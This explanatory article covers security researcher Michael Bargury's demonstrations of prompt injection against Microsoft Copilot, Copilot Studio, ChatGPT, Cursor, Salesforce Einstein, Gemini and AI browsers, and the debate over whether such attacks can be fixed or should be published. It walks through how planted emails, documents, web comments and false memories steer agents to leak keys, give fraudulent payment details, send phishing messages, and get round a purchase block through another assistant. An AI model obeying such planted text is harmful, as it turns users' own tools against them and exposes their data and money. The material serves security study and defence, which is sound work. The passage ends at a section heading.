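# Michael Bargury on prompt injection and the security of AI agents and copilots

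## Who is Michael Bargury, and how did he come to study AI agents?

Michael Bargury is a security researcher who has shown how outsiders can take control of AI assistants by planting text where the assistants will read it. He co-founded Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, and is its chief technology officer. In August 2024, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, he demonstrated five ways for an attacker to manipulate Microsoft's Copilot. Of the few dozen AI sessions at the conference that year, his seemed to draw the most attention, according to Fortune (2024). Before that, he had spent about three years studying the small applications that office workers build for themselves, and much of his thinking about AI agents comes from that work.

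### Prompt injection in one example

An AI assistant that summarises an office worker's email is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the software around it supplies tools, which are functions for searching files, sending a message or opening a web page. A language model that can use tools to act is an AI agent. Microsoft 365 Copilot, called "Copilot" from here on, can read its user's work email, chats and files.

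A mailbox holds far more text than a summary needs, so the software first searches for the relevant messages. It then adds them to the model's input alongside the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Now suppose that one of those emails comes from a stranger and includes an order for the assistant to drop the summary, find a confidential document and send its contents elsewhere. The model receives the request, the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish orders from material to summarise. If it follows the email, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection. This kind is called indirect because the stranger did not type anything into the assistant, but left text where its search would pick it up. The harm depends on the assistant's tools. An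 assistant that can only write summaries will write a false one, but one that can also search files and reach the web can move data out of the company, which security people call exfiltration. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, describes a video of such an attack, in which a user's request to summarise an email sets off a theft of data through Copilot.

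Press reports often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and talks a model into breaking its own content rules. In the mailbox example, the user is the victim. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) equates jailbreaks with "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the chat box. The two overlap, but a stranger who types into a company's chatbot and gets it to reveal payroll data has injected a prompt without making the model break any content rule. Attacks by strangers on company chatbots turned out to be important in Bargury's work.

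### From Azure security to low-code

Bargury worked in the security group of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as a data scientist from 2016 and as a senior architect from 2018 until early 2021, according to Stackforce's *Michael Bargury*. He started and ran security product efforts there for connected devices, APIs and Microsoft's Dynamics business software, according to his Dark Reading columnist profile, *Michael Bargury*. In April 2021 he founded Zenity with Ben Kliger. Both men had led cloud security initiatives at Microsoft, where they encountered the problem Zenity first set out to solve, according to *Secure Low-Code/ No Code App Development*, a page by the investor Intel Capital.

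The problem was low-code software, which lets someone with no training in programming assemble an application from ready-made parts, such as a form, a link to a database, or a rule that saves every incoming invoice to a folder. The industry calls these people citizen developers. Their applications rarely go through the reviews that a company applies to its programmers' work, but they still need a login to reach the company's data. An accountant who builds an expenses app can't ask for a separate account with limited rights, as a professional developer can, so the accountant connects the app with their own login. The app then accesses the company's data as the accountant, no matter who is using it.

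That fault comes first, under the name "account impersonation", in the *OWASP Low-Code/No-Code Top 10*, a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software weaknesses. Bargury has led the project since August 2021. In an example from Cloud Wars, a developer connects an app to a database with an administrator's login. Every user of the app then reaches the data as that administrator, and nobody can tell legitimate use from abuse. The other nine entries include misuse of authorisation, data leakage, insecure settings, poor handling of secrets, and failures to keep logs or an inventory of apps. The sixth entry, injection handling failures, covers a much older problem related to prompt injection, in which a program treats outside data as commands.

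In January 2023, Bargury presented the list in an RSA Conference webcast, *OWASP Top 10 Security Risks for Low-code/No-code*, along with findings from scans of more than 100,000 applications at hundreds of companies. Zenity supports the OWASP project and sells a product that looks for these faults, so it has an interest in how serious they appear. However, the contributors include people from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, a large security company.

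From April 2022 Bargury also wrote a column for the trade publication Dark Reading. His first piece, *Why So Many Security Experts Are Concerned About Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (2022), was about how little security teams could see of these apps. Two months later he named the password problem in *Credential Sharing as a Service* (2022). Some outside experts were more critical than he was. Chris Hughes, security chief at the consultancy Aquia, told Dark Reading that platforms that handle permissions this way were "just not compatible" with secure coding environments.

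Bargury never concluded that companies should forbid the practice. In *You Can't Opt Out of Citizen Development* (2022), he recalled that the security chief of a multinational logistics company had told him the company would never let staff build their own apps, but he argued that low-code was inevitable. In a May 2023 column on generative AI, he found it "difficult to believe" that a ban could last, given the gains in productivity, and proposed automated guardrails to handle security problems in the background. In *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, published at the end of 2024, he still wanted staff to build freely, with security teams stepping in only when someone exceeded an approved level of risk, sometimes with just a nudge.

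### All You Need Is Guest

His first widely reported attack extended the password problem to outsiders. Large companies often give suppliers and consultants guest accounts in their Microsoft systems so that both sides can share files without emailing them. In his August Black Hat talk, *All You Need Is Guest*, Bargury (2023) explained that a guest should start with access to nothing and get only what somebody deliberately shares.

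The weak point was Power Platform, Microsoft's low-code service, which Bargury estimated had about eight million active builders. When an employee links an app to a database, Microsoft stores the login as a "connection" that the employee can share. One option was to share it with everyone in the company's directory, including guests. The recipient never sees the password but can do whatever it allows, under the original employee's name.

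A guest could therefore find connections that careless employees had left open. Most of the talk dealt with getting around the remaining obstacles. Guests had no licence for Power Apps, the part of the platform where the connections appear, but a free trial licence was enough, as The Register's *Microsoft 365 guests + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) reported. A company could set a policy against database connections, but the policy applied only to apps, so the connections themselves still worked. The internal Microsoft service that relays requests to the database accepted them only from approved programs, but Bargury found an approved program that ordinary users could send requests through. The guest could then copy whole customer databases, and the activity looked like the employee's own.

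Bargury released a free tool with the talk, which Zenity Labs' *power-pwn* describes as both offensive and defensive. The tool lists every connection, app and automation an account can reach, then copies the tables and files behind them. He urged companies to run it on their own systems before someone else did.

Microsoft cooperated with Bargury, but he thought its response missed the main problem. He had reported the policy bypass in June 2023. Microsoft acknowledged it, worked with him on his slides and, in the week of the talk, gave administrators a way to exclude guests from "everyone". That November it stopped people from creating connections that a company's policy forbids. When Bargury published the details in May 2024, he objected that existing connections still worked and that employees could still share their logins with the whole company. Microsoft had generally advised companies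 to block risky types of connection in the policy settings. Bargury answered that no company would block the connections that made the platform worth having. He also wrote that his team had found overshared logins at every large company it checked, but he did not say how many that was.

The bugs also raised a dispute about responsibility, because Microsoft had built the sharing button and employees had pressed it. In his closing slides, Bargury asked who looks after the security of apps that business users build. He wanted both sides to do more, with customers checking what their staff were sharing and platforms taking responsibility for the code that runs on them.

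### Copilot Studio and its defaults

In *AI Has Your Business Data* (March 2023), Bargury wrote that no-code tools had lowered the barrier to building software and that AI would eliminate it. In November 2023, OpenAI announced custom GPTs, which let people build a chatbot on their own data without programming. Bargury described the moment as a clear before-and-after in *Enterprise Generative AI Enters Its Citizen Development Era* (2023). The same month, Microsoft announced Copilot Studio, which let office staff build bots. Zenity treated it as another low-code tool and extended its product to cover it within weeks. The bots used the same Power Platform components as the apps Bargury had been studying, including shared logins, but now a language model decided which components to use.

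Bargury's (2024) Black Hat talk of 7 August, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, followed Jill, a fictional finance employee, as she built a bot to answer her colleagues' repetitive questions. She accepted the software's suggestions at each step. Jack, her company's new security chief, grew more distressed as he watched and ended the story in hospital.

The worst suggestion was to skip sign-in. When Copilot Studio launched, a new bot required none by default, so anyone with the link could talk to it, as Silberman explained that December in a Zenity post, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities*. The bot also used its maker's login by default. Either default alone might have done limited damage, but together they let an anonymous visitor query internal files with an employee's access. Bargury told Dark Reading in *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024)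 that makers could embed their own identity in a bot and leave it open to strangers, and he called the result "way overpermissioned."

Other defaults made matters worse. Copilot Studio could ask the user to confirm before a bot did something potentially destructive, but in August 2024 this option was still off by default. A bot also chose which database table to consult based on the user's words, so a visitor could try to get it to consult tables that the maker had never meant to expose. Silberman noted that the transcripts of all the bots' conversations went into one shared table that many people could read.

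To find out how many bots were publicly accessible, Bargury's team built CopilotHunter, an addition to power-pwn that searches the internet for public bots and questions them automatically to learn what they will reveal. It found tens of thousands. Zenity also put the average large American company at about 3,000 bots, 63% of them discoverable online. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* reported this as some 2,000 bots per company that would reveal confidential information, but the figures only show how many bots an outsider can find. Many companies want customers to find their bots, and Silberman himself allowed that a customer-service bot may not need a login. Black Hat's *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), the official summary of the talk, says the team found sensitive data and corporate credentials among the bots it tested, but doesn't give the proportion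 of bots that exposed them.

Before the talk, Microsoft made a Teams login the default for new bots, although Bargury thought the interface all but encouraged makers to switch it off. Existing bots did not change. He told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the issues and had given administrators a way to forbid public bots. Microsoft (2025) later announced that administrators could require sign-in for every agent and stop the recording of transcripts. A stricter sign-in option, still in preview in June 2026, also applies to older bots. According to Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*, agents that do not comply stop responding until their makers update them. These controls take effect only if an administrator turns them on.

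The maker's login has been harder to get rid of. It was the default "for many months", Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), and remained popular after that. Microsoft still permits it by default, while warning that it can expose data only the maker should see. A setting that lets administrators forbid it was due for general release on 25 August 2026, according to a notice on the IT company itelio's site, nearly three years after Copilot Studio appeared. A practical reason for the delay, or at least for leaving the setting off, is that an agent that runs overnight on a schedule has nobody there to sign in, so it fails without a stored login.

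Some of the fifteen problems could not be fixed by changing a setting. A bot could draw its answers from a public web page that somebody else controlled. It chose its actions by comparing a request with descriptions its maker had typed in, so a clumsy description or a hostile message could make it choose the wrong one. Even if Jill corrected every default, her bot's next step would still depend on what it had just read. The day after "15 Ways", Bargury turned to Microsoft's own assistant in "Living off Microsoft Copilot".

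## What did his attacks show, and how did vendors respond?

The finance bot in "15 Ways" was carelessly built, whereas Copilot came ready-made from Microsoft with many layers of protection. Bargury tested whether an attacker could still turn Copilot against its user, and he and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the results at Black Hat on 8 August 2024. He presented attacks on six AI products there in 2025 and on five AI browsers in 2026.

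### 2024: Living off Microsoft Copilot

Bargury's (2024) talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* takes its title from "living off the land", a hackers' term for doing damage with software the victim already has. It began with an attacker who had already broken into an employee's account. For this case, Bargury's team had built LOLCopilot, an addition to power-pwn that questions Copilot automatically. The tool finds the employee's closest contacts, useful documents and password-reset emails. It then looks up the latest exchange with each contact and has Copilot write a phishing message in the employee's style. Lana Salameh built the demonstrations.

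An intruder could do all of this by hand, but more slowly. Futurism quoted Bargury as saying that a hacker who once spent days on one convincing email could now produce hundreds in a few minutes. In TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), he said his team had made LOLCopilot "explicitly very slow" so that criminals would struggle to use it at scale. Sharbat also showed how an intruder could use Copilot to read sensitive material without triggering the company's data-loss controls. Those controls rely on sensitivity labels, but companies leave many documents unlabelled, and Teams messages never carry labels.

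Attacking Copilot from outside was harder. It could reach the web only through Bing, and it was supposed to show no links or images that could carry data out. Bargury told Schwartz that his team had counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, which scanned its inputs, its outputs and many of the steps between. Halfway through the talk, he acknowledged in his slides that an outside attacker still had no way to get in and no way to get data out.

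Attackers could reach Copilot through a victim's inbox, because it searched messages from strangers together with messages from colleagues and did not distinguish between them. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* set out two conditions that an attacker's planted text must meet. Copilot's search must retrieve it when the victim asks a particular question, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. In the post's example, a disgruntled employee shares a file with a colleague, who never opens it. When the colleague asks who will be Microsoft's next chief executive, Copilot names Tamir Sharbat. But it also lists the file as its source, with the disgruntled employee as author, which might make the colleague suspicious.

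Sharbat's bank-details demonstration removed that clue. An employee asks Copilot for a supplier's account number to make a payment. An outside attacker has already sent the employee an email on the same subject. The employee hasn't opened it, but Copilot searches unopened mail too, and the email matches the question so well that the search passes it to the model along with the company's genuine files. The email contains a false account number and instructions to ignore the other results and cite a genuine file as the source. Copilot gives the employee the attacker's account number and cites a real company document.

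The reference is convincing because it appears to show that Copilot took the number from that document. The model writes only a short marker pointing to one of the search results, and Copilot's interface turns the marker into a file name and link, using information that the model never receives. An attacker who controls what the model writes therefore controls which document appears under the answer. "This is still pointing to valid information that this victim actually created," Bargury told Schwartz. The employee would have to open the file and compare the numbers to notice anything wrong.

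In a second attack, by Gal Malka, Copilot answered an ordinary question with a link to a fake Microsoft login page. In the third, by Sharbat, a request for an email summary triggered the data theft. Willison pointed out that the victim still had to click a link before any data left.

Bargury called all three "remote copilot execution", a play on remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of software flaw, which lets an outsider run programs on someone else's computer. Copilot didn't run code, but it searched, wrote and used tools on its user's behalf, and an outsider who took control of it could do the same. The comparison fairly describes who is in control but overstates what the attacker could do in 2024. The attacker had to guess roughly what the victim would ask, and the attacks succeeded only if a person then paid the wrong account, entered a password or clicked.

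Microsoft did not dispute the findings. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* that Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, said the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems. Lazzaro also noted that the attacks were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot this way. Bargury said that Microsoft's people were "working really hard", but he wanted a filter for hidden instructions like the one that keeps malware out of an inbox.

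A year later he reported that the same attacks still worked. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another attack method, which combined prompt injection with two ordinary software bugs. One click on a Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

### 2025: AgentFlayer

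By August 2025 the products could do more on their own, and several of the new attacks no longer needed the victim to make a mistake. Bargury and Sharbat presented six cases under the name AgentFlayer. The table is based on Bargury's own account in *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), published on his blog, mbgsec.

| Product | Way in | What the agent did | Vendor's response by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
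| ChatGPT with Google Drive | A document in Google Drive; the attacker needed only the victim's email address | Searched the victim's Drive for access keys and sent them to the attacker | OpenAI blocked the attack and paid $1,111 |
| Copilot Studio | An email to a company's public agent | Revealed its data and tools, then sent out customer records | Microsoft blocked the attack and paid $8,000 |
| Cursor, a programming assistant, with Jira, a work tracker | A support request that automatically became a Jira ticket | Collected secret keys from a developer's computer and sent them out | Cursor called it a "known issue" and closed the ticket |
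| Salesforce Einstein | A public web form that opens customer-service cases | Changed the email address of every contact, so that customers' mail went through the attacker's server | Salesforce said engineers were working on a fix, gave no date and closed the ticket |
| Google Gemini | An email or calendar invitation | Gave false payment details or a phishing link | Google closed the ticket; the attack still worked |
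| Microsoft Copilot | An email or calendar invitation | Gave a phishing link, as in 2024 | Microsoft closed the ticket; the attack still worked |

Zenity advertised the set as "0Click" methods, but by Bargury's own count only the first four qualify. The Gemini and Copilot attacks required the victim to act on bad advice. In three of the four that qualify, the victim had to give the agent an ordinary task, such as looking through open tickets. Only the Copilot Studio attack required no action by anyone on the victim's side, because the agent answered incoming email on its own.

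That agent was a copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted as a model of what Copilot Studio could do. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, described how an attack could steal all its data. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), he sent it a series of emails that got it to disclose its data sources and tools, and then to email him the account records it could reach. Sharbat explained that such agents often filter their inputs and outputs, but that there was no filter between the model and its tools. The records belonged to Zenity's copy, so McKinsey lost nothing. To show that real agents were exposed, the team searched the internet and found more than 3,500 built with Copilot Studio. Its 2024 search had found tens of thousands. Bargury did not explain the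 difference or say how many of the 3,500 would have leaked their data.

In the table, "blocked" means only that the text used in the attack no longer worked, which is how Bargury described the fixes to ChatGPT and Copilot Studio. SC Media reported that he did not consider the Microsoft problem solved, because an attacker could reword the same instructions. Marina Simakov's work on Cursor gives some support for this. Cursor refused when she asked it directly to find secret keys in a developer's files, but complied when she asked for the same strings under a harmless made-up name. However, her attack assumed that the developer had let Cursor run without asking for approval at each step.

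In its reply, Cursor put much of the responsibility on its users. The connection to Jira used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to outside tools and data. Cursor said that MCP connections to untrusted sources posed a serious risk, and advised developers to review each one and keep to trusted content. The advice is sensible, but a developer might well regard their own company's Jira as trusted. The attacker's text got into Jira because other software had turned a stranger's email into a ticket.

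The ChatGPT case also showed how an attack can outlast a conversation. ChatGPT can save notes about its user, such as a preferred writing style, and the software adds these notes to later conversations. If planted text gets the model to save a false note, that note carries over too. In one demonstration, ChatGPT later answered a request for code by recommending a malicious software library. The user had no reason to connect that advice with a document ChatGPT had read on another day. Microsoft has since described the same danger in AI assistants generally, warning that anyone who can plant instructions in an assistant's memory gains lasting influence over what it tells the user. The method did not always succeed. Bargury published an example in which ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, refused to save a malicious note from a Google Drive document.

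### 2026: PleaseFix

An AI browser contains an agent that reads pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons for its user, who is usually logged in to email, shops and social media. In March 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed attacks on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. That August, Bargury and Stav Cohen presented a wider set of attacks at Black Hat, covering Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The work won a Pwnie Award, a prize for security research, according to Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026).

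They called the attacks PleaseFix, after ClickFix, an older trick that uses a fake error message to get a person to paste a harmful command into their own computer. PleaseFix tricks the agent instead, using a technique Bargury's team calls intent collision. The agent receives a request from its user, reads a page that contains an attacker's instructions, and merges the two into a single plan. It then carries out the attacker's instructions as if they were part of the user's task.

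In one attack from Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, a user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A stranger's comment under the post leads Atlas to a site that presents further actions as part of signing up. Atlas then opens the user's WhatsApp account and sends phishing messages to every contact. In a second attack, Atlas filled the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's code stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers never got past that limit. Instead, Atlas asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order, and the assistant did.

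Since the 1990s, browsers have used the same-origin policy to prevent code from one website from reading or controlling another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the email open in the next. The policy doesn't restrict AI agents, which are useful because they can read every tab and act on any site where the user is logged in. A malicious page can therefore bypass the policy if it can get the agent to act on its behalf. Older attacks that tricked a browser into sending requests in the user's name become possible again, even though every website involved is working correctly.

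How far the attacks went varied with what each browser's agent could reach:

- **Claude in Chrome:** an email led the agent to leak the user's inbox and share their Google Drive, and the attacker took over accounts on other services.
- **Comet:** a calendar invitation gave the attacker access to files on the user's computer and to the user's password manager.
- **Gemini and Edge:** the agents reached software running on the user's own machine. With Gemini the attacker gained control of the machine, as also happened with Comet, and with Edge the agent corrupted a database.

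The team also found a successor to the planted memories of 2025. With one click, an attacker could add false entries to the browser's history. The agent later treated those entries as facts about its user.

The vendors disagreed about whether the attacks revealed a flaw. Zenity reported the Claude attack to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service for handling such reports. A month later the report was closed as "informative", meaning that it contained useful information but didn't call for a fix. HackerOne closed a second report, on account takeover, as a duplicate of the first, and Anthropic ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*. OpenAI received the Atlas findings on 11 January 2026. In February it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was actively working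 on resistance to such attacks. It had already said in December that some attacks of this kind would probably persist, as Nolan (2025) reported. Neither company had patched the attacks when Zenity published the details in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

Perplexity blocked Comet's agent from opening files on the user's computer before the March disclosure. Zenity's researchers got around the block twice and reported both methods, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. The password-manager company 1Password said the cause was in Perplexity's browser, not in 1Password's own product. Zenity also notified Google and Microsoft. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that some of the five vendors had issued fixes and that others considered the behaviour intended, but did not say which.

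Bargury partly agreed with them on that last point. In the summary of a later talk, *PleaseFix*, he called the features behind the attacks "design choices, not vulnerabilities" (Bargury, 2026). He meant it as a criticism, because he thought the companies had knowingly given up decades of browser security. But he also credited some of them with defences that had made his team's work difficult, and mentioned working with vendors on improvements.

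### How often do the attacks work?

Bargury's videos show that an attack can succeed, but not how many attempts it took or whether the same text would work later on another user's account. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. A low success rate may be enough for a criminal who can email thousands of people. Still, the difference between one in two and one in a thousand matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to let staff use one of these products.

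Atlas detected the team's first malicious page and refused to continue, although a similar page had worked against Comet. The researchers called Atlas the most hardened AI browser they had tested, and they had to get past several filters before the WhatsApp attack worked. They did not record how long this took or how reliable the finished attack was.

It is also unclear how well the attacks work against newer models. Zenity had reported the Claude and Atlas attacks by mid-January 2026, and AI companies replace their models every few months. In August Zenity wrote that the Claude risks persisted, but gave no success rates for either the old or the new models.

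Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation argued in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that measuring such risks is a necessary step towards reducing them. The independent results so far are coarse. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* that researchers tested seven AI browsers and found four vulnerable to attacks that got the agent to hand over personal data. That count doesn't show how often an attack on any of the four would succeed.

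## Why does he say prompt injection cannot be patched?

"Prompt injection can't be fixed," Bargury wrote in a 2025 blog essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. This is his main conclusion, and a lower success rate for attacks would not change it. A vendor can block the text of one attack, but Bargury expects another text to work, often by the end of the same day. His reasons concern how language models process text, so he applies them to every vendor.

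### The argument

As in the mailbox example, a language model receives orders and documents in a single stream of text. A developer can put markers around a document and tell the model to ignore any orders inside it. But the markers and the warning are also text, and the model's training determines whether it follows them. In July 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT control of a web browser, Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, "Instructions are data."

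Nobody can trace which part of a language model's input caused a particular action, either. In an ordinary program, an analyst can follow a visitor's input from the web form to the database command that uses it, and can sometimes prove that no unsafe route exists. An agent's logs, by contrast, may show that it opened a file and then searched the web, but not whether the search included words from the file or happened because of an instruction in it. A developer therefore can't prove that a stranger's document had no influence on what the agent did next.

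Vendors have no specific fault to repair, so they block the attacks they have seen, and attackers reword them. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe the same pattern in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. A model may refuse a request in plain words and then comply when it is presented as a story or a picture. They conclude that vendors can block individual techniques, but that no general safeguard is possible with today's models.

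Bargury infers that a successful injection shows what the vendor decided to build. If an agent can read a stranger's email and send files, anyone who takes control of it can send files. "It's not a bug, it's a design choice," he wrote. The vendor could remove the risk by removing the ability, but customers want agents that can act. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI labs' industry body, accepts that security and usability trade off. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents and the people who use them. Bargury objects that vendors make most of the choices and users have to accept them.

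He often compares the problem with SQL injection, a common weakness in websites from the late 1990s. A site that looked up customers by name might insert a visitor's input directly into a command written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL instead of a name could change the command and read the whole customer table. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database interprets the command before it processes the text, and nothing in the text can alter the command. Bargury considers SQL injection solved as a technical problem, although companies still have to find and replace their unsafe code. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it has to interpret a document to summarise it, and any instructions in the document are part of what it interprets.

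These premises show that nobody can currently guarantee a model's resistance, but someone might later. Schneier and Raghavan call the problem "unsolvable" in one paragraph, but in the next they say that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. Bargury makes a stronger claim: "There will always be a counter-example." He supports it with a long record of broken products, which is good evidence about the models of 2024 to 2026 and weaker evidence about later ones. A reader commenting on Schneier and Raghavan's essay cites a mathematical argument by cryptographers that a filter weaker than the model it protects will always miss some attacks, because the attacker can encode a message that only the stronger model can decode. This argument is about filters, though, and a model might still learn to disregard the message after decoding it.

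### Is the fault in the model or the application?

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, agrees that prompt injection may be unavoidable but argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that it is usually the way an attack is delivered, not the flaw itself. He gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's email. A message from an attacker could get the assistant to leak private data by loading an image from the attacker's website with the data in the image's address, by emailing the data out, or by fetching a web page whose address contains the data. Each leak has its own fix: block images from unknown sites, ask the user before sending anything, and fetch only addresses the user supplied. Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real fault is in what the application lets the model's output do.

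He also complains that companies that pay bug bounties often reject a report as a duplicate of an earlier one because both mention prompt injection, even when the flaws need different fixes. Zenity's second report on Claude in Chrome may be an example.

For the remaining 5%, Thacker gives the example of an AI that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who plants text in the logs can make it overlook a break-in. Removing the AI's tools wouldn't help, because the wrong answer itself does the damage, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of using an AI. Sharbat's bank-details attack on Copilot is hard to prevent for the same reasons, so Bargury's demonstrations include some of the cases Thacker finds hardest to fix.

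Daniel Miessler, a security writer and a friend of Thacker's, replied in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025) that injection is a vulnerability even if nobody can patch it. He argued that the Pope is vulnerable when he walks through crowds of strangers, even though his job requires it. Miessler also noted that the industry has always classed SQL injection as a vulnerability because the system confuses commands with data, as it does in prompt injection. He worries that if engineers accept injection as unavoidable, they will stop looking for new designs, such as a way to sign genuine instructions so that a model could recognise them.

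Like Thacker, Bargury wants vendors to look at the agent's architecture instead of the attacker's wording. Like Miessler, he thinks the root problem is that the model confuses orders with data. He avoids calling single injections "vulnerabilities" because the word suggests that a patch will follow. He isn't consistent, though. In the 2026 summary, he denied that the browsers' features were vulnerabilities but introduced PleaseFix as "a new vulnerability class".

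### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor in private and wait for a fix before publishing. The delay protects users only if a fix arrives. Bargury expects no fix for prompt injection, so he wants researchers to treat injections like malware. Someone who finds a new virus shares it, or a digital fingerprint of it, so that everyone can watch for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Nobody considers malware fixed once one sample is on a blocklist. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he also says that organisations can't make informed choices about AI without seeing vivid examples of what could go wrong. He would keep private reports for flaws in an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have taken a risk without realising it.

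The comparison with malware is imperfect. A fingerprint lets a defender recognise a malware file without giving anyone a working copy, but it would be useless for an injection as soon as the attacker changed a word. A researcher therefore has to publish either the attack itself or a description of how it works.

Bargury has been more conventional in practice than in his essay. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported their attacks to the vendors first and accepted two bounties. When they published the Salesforce and Gemini attacks, which nobody had fixed, he noted on mbgsec that more than 90 days had passed, a common waiting period in the industry. In the same post he marked the ChatGPT attack as "fixed", a word his essay objects to, though he qualified it. His team then waited about seven months to publish its attacks on Claude and Atlas. His exception for architecture covers much of this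 practice, because the reports described ways for data to leave a system as well as particular phrases. But by his own standard, private reporting did little for users when the vendor responded only by blocking a phrase.

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes about AI security, also believes that no patch is possible, and concludes that researchers should keep their prompts secret. Cox argues that a published prompt gives attackers something that once worked and that they can vary until it works again, while defenders learn nothing that helps them close the hole. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied that defenders do benefit, because people need to know how attacks work to build controls, and controls that stop 50% to 90% of attacks still reduce risk. He added that capable attackers can already generate variations automatically, and that the professional testers he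 knows don't publish prompts that worked against their clients.

Cox's objection is strongest against collections of ready-to-use prompts. It is weaker against Bargury's main reason for publishing, which is to let customers judge a product before they rely on it. Customers can do that from a video and an account of what the attacker gained, without seeing the exact prompt.

### From "prompt injection" to "AIjacking"

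Bargury came to think that Willison's term "prompt injection" was part of the problem. The term helped security teams take the threat seriously, because many of their leaders had lived through SQL injection, but it also led them to expect a similar fix. In *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection*, Bargury objects that the term suggests a well-behaved AI that bad input has contaminated. In his view, a model does not reliably follow instructions in the first place. It may serve its user's goals, an attacker's goals or "its own internal goals", and an attacker only has to push it toward the attacker's goals, for example with planted text or traps in its training data.

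He proposed the term "AIjacking" because it describes the result, an attacker controlling someone else's agent, without specifying the method. The term also draws attention to the agent's tools. An attacker who changes the agent's goal doesn't need to plan every step, because the agent will work out how to use its access.

If Bargury is right about goals, AI security becomes harder to separate from AI safety. Security people protect a system from attackers, while safety researchers also worry about harm the system causes without an attacker, for instance by pursuing a goal nobody intended. A company whose agent emails customer records to a stranger suffers the same loss either way. A rule that stops the agent from emailing those records would prevent the loss in both cases, whereas a filter that searches incoming mail for hidden orders would help only against an attacker. The distinction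 still matters because an attacker studies the defences and tries again. Bargury's demonstrations all involve an attacker, so they are not evidence that models have goals of their own, and his essay gives no example of a model that does.

An attack from August 2026 supports Bargury's complaint that the term "prompt injection" is too narrow. Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, and was relying on it to protect users from prompt injection. Willison reported in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's own estimate, worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, and malware ended up running. A reader objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website, and Willison (2026) agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection.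 "AIjacking" doesn't fit perfectly either, since the agent's goal doesn't seem to have changed. Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

By March 2026 Bargury was using plainer language. The Daily Perspective's *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes him telling The Register that "AI is just gullible" and that prompt injection is "actually just persuasion". The article is AI-generated, but the podcaster Jeremy Snyder (2026), in *This Week in AI Security*, reported the same argument from the RSA Conference that week. Bargury said "prompt injection" was too technical a term. His team's attack on Cursor was easier to explain as a trick, since it presented the search for a developer's secret keys as a treasure hunt.

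Schneier and Raghavan also call models "far more gullible than people". A drive-through worker won't hand over the cash drawer because a customer asks for it, and will fetch the manager if something seems odd. A model tends to answer without checking, partly because companies train it to be agreeable and confident. Companies could change that training, so this part of the problem may be curable.

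The new wording has a drawback for Bargury, because employers train people who fall for scams, and training is the remedy he trusts least for models. But employers also limit how much money one person can pay out alone, and that comparison fits his argument better.

### Keeping documents away from decisions

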